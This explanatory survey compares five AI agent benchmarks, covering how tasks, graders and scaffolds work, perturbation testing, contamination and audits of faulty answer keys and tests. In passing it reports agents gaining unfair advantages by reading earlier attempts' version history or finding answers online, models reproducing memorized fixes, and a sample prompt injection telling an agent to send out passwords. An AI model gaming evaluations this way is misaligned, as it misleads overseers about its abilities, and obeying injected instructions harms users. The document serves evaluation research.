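# Five benchmarks for AI agents compared: τ²-bench, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and MCP-Atlas

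## What an agent benchmark is made of, and what it means to perturb one

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions. Software around the model lets it run commands, edit files, search databases and write to people, and returns the results to it. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a way of running them and a way of marking the results, so that researchers can compare agents. The score describes how an agent did with one choice of wording, one set of tools and one machine, all of which vary in ordinary use. To find out how much the score depends on these conditions, researchers perturb the benchmark, meaning they deliberately change something in it, and run the agent again.

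AI developers use these five benchmarks to show what their models can do in different kinds of work. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions at the frontier of knowledge, written by experts in each field, and each question has one answer that a grader can check. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives a real bug report from a Python project and must fix the code. In Terminal-Bench, it must complete a whole technical job at a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source. In MCP-Atlas, it must find the right tools on real servers and combine what they return into an answer. In τ²-bench (τ is the Greek letter tau), it must help a company's simulated customer without breaking the company's written policy.

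MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard by which agents discover and call tools. A program called a server offers the tools, such as a weather lookup or a search over a company's files. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and inputs. It then sends a call with the specified inputs and reads the result. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol as the standard layer for discovering and calling tools. The protocol lets an agent use an unfamiliar server, but the agent's only information about a new tool comes from that list.

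### One task and its five parts

A benchmark has five parts: a task, an environment, an agent, a grader and a rule that combines many grades into one score. Suppose a public library's lending software charges a late fee for books returned on the day they are due, and someone turns this bug into a benchmark task.

The task is the text that the agent receives, together with a definition of success. Here the text reads, "Readers are paying a fee for books returned on the due date. Please fix this." The environment is whatever the agent acts on. In this case it is a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer's files and programs, with the library's code as it stood before the repair. Every attempt has to start from the same clean copy. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by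 reading the version history of earlier attempts.

The agent lists the files, opens the one that computes fees and finds a comparison that checks for "on or after the due date" when it should check for "after". It changes the comparison, runs the program and replies that the bug is fixed. The full record of messages, actions and results is called the trajectory.

Then the grader determines whether the attempt succeeded. In this case the grader is a set of hidden tests, which check that a book returned on the due date incurs no fee, that a book returned a day late incurs the usual fee, and that everything that worked before still works. The agent's closing message doesn't affect the result. Other graders compare an answer with a key, inspect a database or have a second language model judge the reply.

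*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) says a benchmark needs task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader accepts an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. If the library's tests never include a late book, the benchmark lacks outcome validity, because an agent can pass by removing fees altogether. KernelBench, which tests writing code for graphics chips, lacked task validity because the correct answers stayed in the chip's memory, where agents could read them.

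The scoring rule comes last. The simplest is the pass rate, the percentage of attempts that the grader accepts. Some benchmarks give partial credit, and some report pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The harness is the software that sets up the tasks, runs the agent and collects the grades.

Engineers increasingly build these parts so that each can be changed separately. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) separates the task, the agent and the environment, so a tester can replace one and leave the others alone. Perturbation depends on this separation because if only one thing differs between two runs, a lasting difference in the scores has only one likely cause.

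### Turns and steps

A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does until it replies. A step is one action by the agent, such as a shell command or a tool call. The library repair takes a single turn, but it might take eight steps, or two hundred if the code is large and the first few ideas fail. A customer who wants to change an order may exchange a dozen messages with an agent that consults the database only four times. In a "single-turn" task, nobody speaks to the agent while it works, but the agent may take many steps.

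*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same programming work with the instructions given all at once and bit by bit. When the models got the full instructions for each of 75 tasks in one message, they averaged between 54 and 109 steps per task. When a simulated developer revealed the requirements gradually, most of the models received about seven messages per task, and the averages rose to between 144 and 425 steps. One session ran to 27 messages and over a thousand steps. The requests in MCP-Atlas are also single-turn, but the reference solutions average nearly ten tool calls.

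Researchers define these words differently, so anyone comparing papers has to check them. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses "turn" for any single action by the agent or the customer, while *HE-SNR* (2026) uses it for each action in a bug repair. *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a language model, sets a limit of 250 "steps" on SWE-bench Verified and 250 "episodes" on Terminal-Bench. An episode is one round of looking at the current state and planning a whole sequence of commands, so the two limits are probably not comparable.

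### A score belongs to a model and its scaffold

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies the prompt and tools and passes results back. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and *AgentCompass* (2026) calls it the "harness", but either name can be confused with the software that runs the benchmark. A score measures the model and scaffold together, so "model X scores 70%" is always short for "model X scores 70% in scaffold Y".

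The scaffold can make a large difference to a score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran the same models in different scaffolds. On a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold designed for code repair beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. The second result is more troublesome because it means no fixed adjustment for the scaffold would turn the scores into a ranking of models alone. Allowing retries can also change a score. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, cite an agent running GPT-5 that went from 65.6% to 69.9% on OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, when its makers switched from a single attempt to the best of ten.

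One remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) does this with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small scaffold with few built-in tricks. Differences in score then come mostly from the models, though the models might rank differently in commercial scaffolds. The scaffold can also affect the results of perturbations. If a tester makes tool results longer and the scaffold cuts them off after a few thousand characters, the agent may never see the line it needs, and a better model would not help.

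### Contamination and saturation

Two problems can make a score meaningless even before anyone perturbs the benchmark. The first is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. If the library's repaired code was on a public website when a developer gathered training text, the model may reproduce the repair from memory, and its pass is poor evidence that it can find faults. The second is that answers can leak while the agent is running. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents on a web-research benchmark located its answers online. They also discarded all their results from one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark because the scaffold's built-in examples came from that benchmark.

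A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to above 80% within a year. When scores are near the maximum, the only unsolved tasks are the hardest ones and any that are broken, so a much better model may gain only a point or two. A perturbation can sometimes separate these agents again, because two agents that pass nearly every task may lose different amounts when conditions change.

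### Two conditions for a perturbation

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a task's inputs or environment that leaves the task solvable and its correct outcome the same. If a tester cuts the words "on the due date" from the library's bug report, and nothing in the code or its documents states when fees should begin, no agent could know what to repair. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires perturbed tasks to remain solvable because a failure might otherwise be due to the task and not the agent. If the tester instead rewrites the report to ask for a week's grace before any fee, an agent can still make the repair, but the correct repair is different, so the tester has written a new task.

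The library's program can supply an example of each main kind of perturbation:

- Wording: the report reads "Borrowers get charged even when they bring a book back on the last permitted day."
- User: the librarian writes only "the fees are wrong" and mentions the due date when the agent asks.
- Tool: the command for searching the code has a new name, which the agent's list of tools shows correctly.
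- Code: a variable called `due_date` is now called `d2` throughout, and the program behaves as before, fault included.
- Machine: the container has half the memory, so the tests run slowly but still finish.

The same small repair is correct in every case, and the same tests confirm it. Published perturbations follow this pattern. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) changes only the names of an agent's tools, and returns an error whenever the agent uses an old name. Testers can also vary the strength of a perturbation. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) ranges from swapping synonyms to full paraphrase, and separately makes tool calls fail at rates from 5–10% up to 25–30%.

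*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) deletes facts that a task requires, but only where the agent can recover them by looking elsewhere or by asking. In one task, the agent has to work out how much value an acquisition adds. The researchers removed the buyer's valuation multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent neither reread the slides nor asked, and reported $2,097 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

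Testers have to check that a changed task meets both conditions, and the checks are imperfect. Xu and colleagues use a second language model to confirm that only one thing changed, that the goal is the same, that a path to success remains and that the task still runs. If a benchmark includes a working solution, testers can also rerun that solution after the change. Terminal-Bench includes one, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Conversations are harder to verify. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated developer sometimes left out a requirement that the tests enforced. Such cases made up about 12% of the causes assigned to failures, so the simulator was responsible for some of the drop in that experiment.

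Whether a task is solvable also depends on the time limit. *Motif 3* and *Timeout Cascades* both run SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent with at most 250 steps, but *Motif 3* allows four hours per task and *Timeout Cascades* allows two. On a slow machine, a task could be solvable in four hours but not in two.

### Accidents, attacks and robustness

The disturbances discussed here are mainly accidental, such as a server that times out, a customer who rambles or a colleague who renames a file. They differ from deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone might plant a sentence in a web page telling the agent to send out passwords. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also studies natural variation and incidental faults and leaves out attacks. The distinction blurs when researchers look for the worst possible accident. Wang and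 colleagues took their kinds of noise from records of real use, but then had a language model write the noise and tuned that model's instructions to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible. Performance losses under such noise are probably larger than those that typical accidents would cause.

Robustness is how much of its unperturbed performance an agent keeps. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as a ratio,

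robustness = pass rate under perturbation ÷ pass rate without it,

and cap it at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a robustness of 0.75, and so has one that falls from 40% to 30%. Plain subtraction would make the weaker agent look twice as steady, only because it had less to lose.

Agents with equal scores can differ widely in robustness. On APEX-Agents, a set of office tasks from banking, consulting and law, Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 in the ordinary version. Under perturbation they scored 54.1 and 36.4, so the ratios of perturbed to ordinary score were about 0.85 and 0.57. The ordinary scores come from a single run of each of 25 tasks, so chance has some effect on the exact figures. The ratio can also mislead on its own, because an agent that passes 10% of its tasks both before and after a change has a perfect ratio of 1 but fails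 90% of the tasks.

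## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions with one checkable answer

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the only one of the five benchmarks that doesn't require an environment. In its basic form, a model reads a question, writes one reply and gets a mark. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* because the older academic tests had become too easy. The best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects.

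### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe how the organizers chose the questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. Each question had to be original, or at least a non-trivial synthesis of published work. It also needed a written solution and one short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not find.

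Several leading models tried each question before any reviewer saw it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed each question one to three times and helped the writers improve them. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which organizers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

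The public set now has 2,500 questions. The first version of the *Humanity's Last Exam* paper described 3,000, but the makers revised the set after inviting public comment and checking for answers that were easy to look up. They also keep a private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones were probably in its training data.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%. About 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and about 14% require the model to read an image. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone.

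The filter pushed early scores toward zero by design. Models still got a few questions right because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the consortium warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The filter probably lowered scores most for the models used in it, so scores may have risen at first partly because newer models had not been used to select the questions.

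### A sample question, worked through

One of the published sample questions, from computer science, is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines connecting some of them. In plain words, two tokens stand on neighboring points. At each step, a randomly chosen token moves to a random neighbor of the *other* token's point, so it may stay where it is. On which graphs does this process always settle into a single long-run pattern in which every possible placement of the two tokens is equally likely?

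The five options turn on whether the graph is connected, meaning that a path leads from any point to any other, and whether it is bipartite, meaning that its points fall into two groups with every line running from one group to the other:

- A: all non-bipartite regular graphs (each point has the same number of lines)
- B: all connected cubic graphs (each point has three lines)
- C: all connected graphs
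- D: all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: all connected bipartite graphs

The consortium prints the question without its answer, but a short argument gives the answer. Suppose the second token stands on a point with *d* neighbors. The chance that the first token moves from one of these neighbors to another in a single step is 1/2 × 1/*d*, and the chance of the reverse move is the same. Every move is therefore as likely as its reverse, so if all placements are equally likely at one moment, they stay equally likely. This holds on any graph. It remains to check whether the tokens can get from every placement to every other.

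The tokens cannot reach every placement if the graph is in separate pieces, which rules out A. They also cannot do so on a bipartite graph. A token moves only between neighbors of one point, and those neighbors all belong to the same group, so the token never leaves the group where it started. That rules out C and E, and also B, since the corners and edges of a cube form a connected cubic graph that is bipartite. A connected graph that isn't bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of lines. The tokens can switch groups by going around this loop, so they can reach every placement. Because a token sometimes stays where it is, the process can't get stuck in a repeating cycle, so it settles and the answer is D.

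A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with five options has a one-in-five chance of picking the correct letter. When the models used to screen questions reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the question writers to change the question, for example by adding options.

### Grading and calibration error

The model is prompted to give its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the makers' own runs, grades the final answer but not the reasoning. It compares the answer with the answer key and accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

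The confidence figures go into a second measure, calibration error, which is the typical gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. Among the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 50% confidence, half are correct. To compute the error, a tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and takes a root mean square over the groups:

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (aᵢ − cᵢ)² )

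Here *N* is the number of answers, nᵢ the number in group *i*, aᵢ the share of that group that is correct and cᵢ its average stated confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 of its answers and gets 6 of those right, a gap of 0.8 between confidence and accuracy. It states 50% confidence in the other 40 and gets 8 right, a gap of 0.3. The calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.09), or about 65%.

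GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89%. A model that always claimed complete certainty would have a calibration error of 100% minus its accuracy. For GPT-4o that is about 97%, so it was nearly as overconfident as it could be. GPT-5, with an accuracy of 25.3%, would have had an error of about 75% if it had always claimed certainty. Its actual error was 50%, so it lowered its confidence on at least some of the questions it got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as accurate, at 21.6%, but its error was 72%, close to the 78% it would have had if it had always claimed certainty.

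### With and without tools

Without tools, the model takes no actions, so it isn't an agent. A tester can perturb little besides the question itself, for example by rewording it. Once the model can search the web and run code, each question becomes a single-turn agentic task with many possible steps. On the token question, an agent could simulate the process on a triangle and a cube and see the difference. On the hummingbird question, it would have to find a description of the bird's anatomy.

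The makers' official leaderboard excludes tool use, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a separate ranking created to cover it. Developers often publish scores both with and without tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results on data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 scored 42.7% without tools and 60.0% with them, according to *HLE With Tools*, LLM Reference's catalog of published scores.

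Tools added about 8 points in the first case and 17 in the second. A model with more gaps in its knowledge may gain more from searching, but the two runs are hard to compare. DeepSeek did not specify its tools. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens (word fragments) on a question, with its history condensed every 50,000 tokens, while another run in the catalog had the same kinds of tools and a cap of one million. The web also changes, so the same agent will face a somewhat different environment a few months later.

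Search creates a further problem because the questions are public and people discuss them online. According to Scale Labs, the makers tested the questions on models with web search when they built the set, removed those whose answers were easy to look up, and replaced some from a backup pool. That check could not cover pages that people wrote about HLE afterwards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known pages of this kind from both the search and the fetching tool. Another Claude model then read every transcript and flagged answers that seemed to come from such a page, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. This should catch most outright copying, though the blocklist covers only pages that someone has already found.

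### Wrong and disputed answer keys

The filter that made the questions hard also let bad ones through. If a writer's answer key is wrong and a model gives the right answer, the filter counts the model's answer as wrong and the question advances. If just 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would make up 1,400, or about 11%, of the 13,000 questions that reached human review. The reviewers had little chance to catch them. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

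The Decoder was covering a July 2025 review by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using an agent that searches the scientific literature and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

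One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, as Metacelsus points out in the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this synthetic element, each of which decayed in about a millisecond, and theory suggests that it would be a solid in bulk. A chemist could reasonably answer "radon" and be marked wrong.

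Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded with their own checks. They found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer, the rate was 25%. This suggests that some apparent errors are reviewers' mistakes that a second opinion would correct, which may explain part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30%. Even at 15.4%, nearly one answer in six is in doubt. Phan and colleagues also started HLE-Rolling, a version that they keep updating. FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its review.

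*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later project, distinguishes between defects in the question, the answer and the written solution. A question may give too little information to determine an answer, or rely on a claim that later theory has overturned. An answer may contradict the solution or cover only part of what the question asks. A solution may apply a rule outside the field where it holds. Only defects in the question or the answer can change a model's score, because the judge compares just the final answers.

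The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original with it in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The models get one attempt per question and no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The same page lists the questions as not private, so the refined set is still open to contamination.

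### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the first results, OpenAI's o1 led the models that could read images, with 8.0%. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5%, but only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

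| Model | Without tools | With tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | The consortium |
| o1 | 8.0% | – | The consortium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – | The consortium |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | The consortium |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | LLM Reference |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | *Humanity's Last Exam* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | Anthropic |

Scores for models without tools rose from 8% to above 56%, which is far too much for differences in tools or judges to explain. Smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. Some scores also reflect a developer's safety rules, not just what the model knows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in a test by Artificial Analysis although it refused 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the rest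 right.

If all the answers in the key that experts disputed are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85% on the original test, so Claude Fable 5.2 may have only about ten points left to gain. A model that scored well above 85% would have to be matching some of the wrong answers, most likely because it had access to the answer key.

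## SWE-bench Verified: fixing real bugs in Python projects

SWE-bench Verified grades a bug fix by running the repaired program. An answer key like HLE's would not work, because programmers can fix the same bug in many different ways. The 500 tasks come from real bug reports in twelve Python projects, and the people who fixed each original bug supplied the tests that decide whether a repair passes.

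### How a resolved issue becomes a task

The twelve projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge into the code if they accept it. Many pull requests contain both a fix and new tests to confirm that it works.

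To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from these projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests with and without each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. The remaining 2,294 became the tasks in the original SWE-bench.

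For each task, the harness resets the repository to its state just before the repair. The agent receives this code and the text of the issue. It does not see the original repair, known as the reference patch, or the tests. (A patch is a list of lines to add and remove.) The agent explores the code, edits it and submits its own patch, and the harness runs two sets of tests on the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. They check that the agent fixed the problem.
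- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the original repair. They check that the agent broke nothing else.

The agent resolves a task only if every test in both sets passes, so a patch that passes nine out of ten tests gets no credit. The score is the share of tasks resolved.

In the original set, the average issue has 195 words, the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the average reference patch changes 33 lines. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the code to change. In the first experiments, models couldn't search the repository themselves. A search program picked some files, and the model wrote a patch in one reply. In one common setting, the search missed every relevant file almost half the time. Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and only 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the correct files. By August 2024,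 the best agents resolved 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### One bug, from report to grade

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns `kernS`, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy. The function turns text into an algebraic expression, but according to the issue, it crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue includes a few lines of code that cause the crash, the line where it happens (`hit = kern in s`) and the error message, which shows that the program used the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

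An agent would probably run the example first to see the crash. It would then open the file that contains `kernS` and look for where `kern` gets its value. The error means that the function can reach the line that uses `kern` without first giving it a value. The agent could change the code so that this line runs only when `kern` has a value, and set `hit` to false otherwise. It would then run the example again and submit its patch.

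The original pull request added this check to the project's tests:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The function must return the right expression, so an agent that only suppressed the error and returned nothing would fail. But the check does not depend on how the agent fixed the function. The pass-to-pass tests then check whether features that worked before still work. These tests come only from the test files that the original pull request changed (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*), so a patch can break another part of the library and still pass.

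Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were less fair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. The natural fix is to make the option work, but the hidden test checks for a warning that the option is out of date, in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing the pull request. The agent can't see that discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

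### How annotators chose the 500 tasks

In 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team set out to remove such tasks. They had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three developers separately reviewed each task, judging whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team removed a task if any of its three reviewers rated either problem 2 or 3.

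The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults ruled out 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. A single strict reviewer could remove a task, so the process probably discarded many sound ones.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, which could explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as we would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

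The developers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. The table combines OpenAI's counts with Brand and Denain's figures for the size of the reference patches.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – |

These times may be too low. Brand and Denain cite an experiment by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may not have known the code.

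Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django, a framework for building websites. The five largest projects supply over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest about 8%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore mostly measures small repairs to a few famous projects, whose code is probably in the training data of any model trained on public software.

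### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

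The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests rejected correct fixes over details that the issue never specified. In 18.8%, they checked for behavior not requested in the issue. Another 5.1% had other faults.

One task with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for type information in the diagrams that Pylint draws. The original programmer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails before the tests start. A SymPy task has tests that are too broad. The original pull request fixed three issues in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives the text of only one.

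The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are likely to be most common. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, though there may be more faulty tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Brand and Denain had put the rate at 5–10% in June 2025. They examined 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 to be invalid. Their estimate may have been lower partly because it left out faults in tasks that most of the agents solved.

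If no agent could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 relied on knowledge of later Django versions, writing in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". A model can therefore pass a narrow test because it has already seen the answer.

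### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the issue, the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. One judging model rated how much each reply revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away in its questions.

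All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, yet it described the issue and gave the exact code change with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a few words from another Django issue and produced the exact condition that the fix added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. A good programmer might guess a one-line fix, but not the line numbers or the wording of a comment.

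OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks each model could recall. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this for four other models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave the model no access to the code and revealed each issue in parts, starting with the vaguest part. Human experts checked each reply for details the model had not yet received. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The models also solved fewer tasks when the researchers disguised the code.

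The 18% figure is better evidence that models have memorized specific solutions than the 65% figure, which includes cases in which a model named only the right file or function. A model could sometimes infer these from general knowledge of the project. In an earlier experiment cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but also up to 53% of the time for code from outside the benchmark.

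Some issues already contain the solution. The same paper cites a finding that 32.67% of successful patches on SWE-bench were for tasks where the solution appeared in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. Such tasks still resemble real work, but they test an agent's ability to apply a suggested fix more than its ability to find one.

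OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic instead screened the tasks for signs of memorization and left the flagged ones out of its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026).

### SWE-bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had released it in September 2025 to address the same weaknesses. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets. The first set has 731 public tasks. Scale keeps another 858 private to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from startups' private code.

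The open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro use "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI developers to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The license doesn't prevent developers from training on the code, which is still on the public web. In February, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro as well, but it was much rarer, and no model reproduced a whole patch.

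The repairs are also larger. Deng and colleagues excluded small edits, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. People also added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect, so that narrow tests would not reject good work. With these additions, the Pylint task would have included the name `get_annotation`.

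These additions did not solve the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then ran each flagged task's tests and read past attempts at it, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

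Some tests were too strict, and some checked for requirements the agent could not reasonably infer. Other task descriptions pointed toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library where the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The audit also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Removing the broken tasks would therefore not necessarily raise scores, since some faults lower them and others inflate them.

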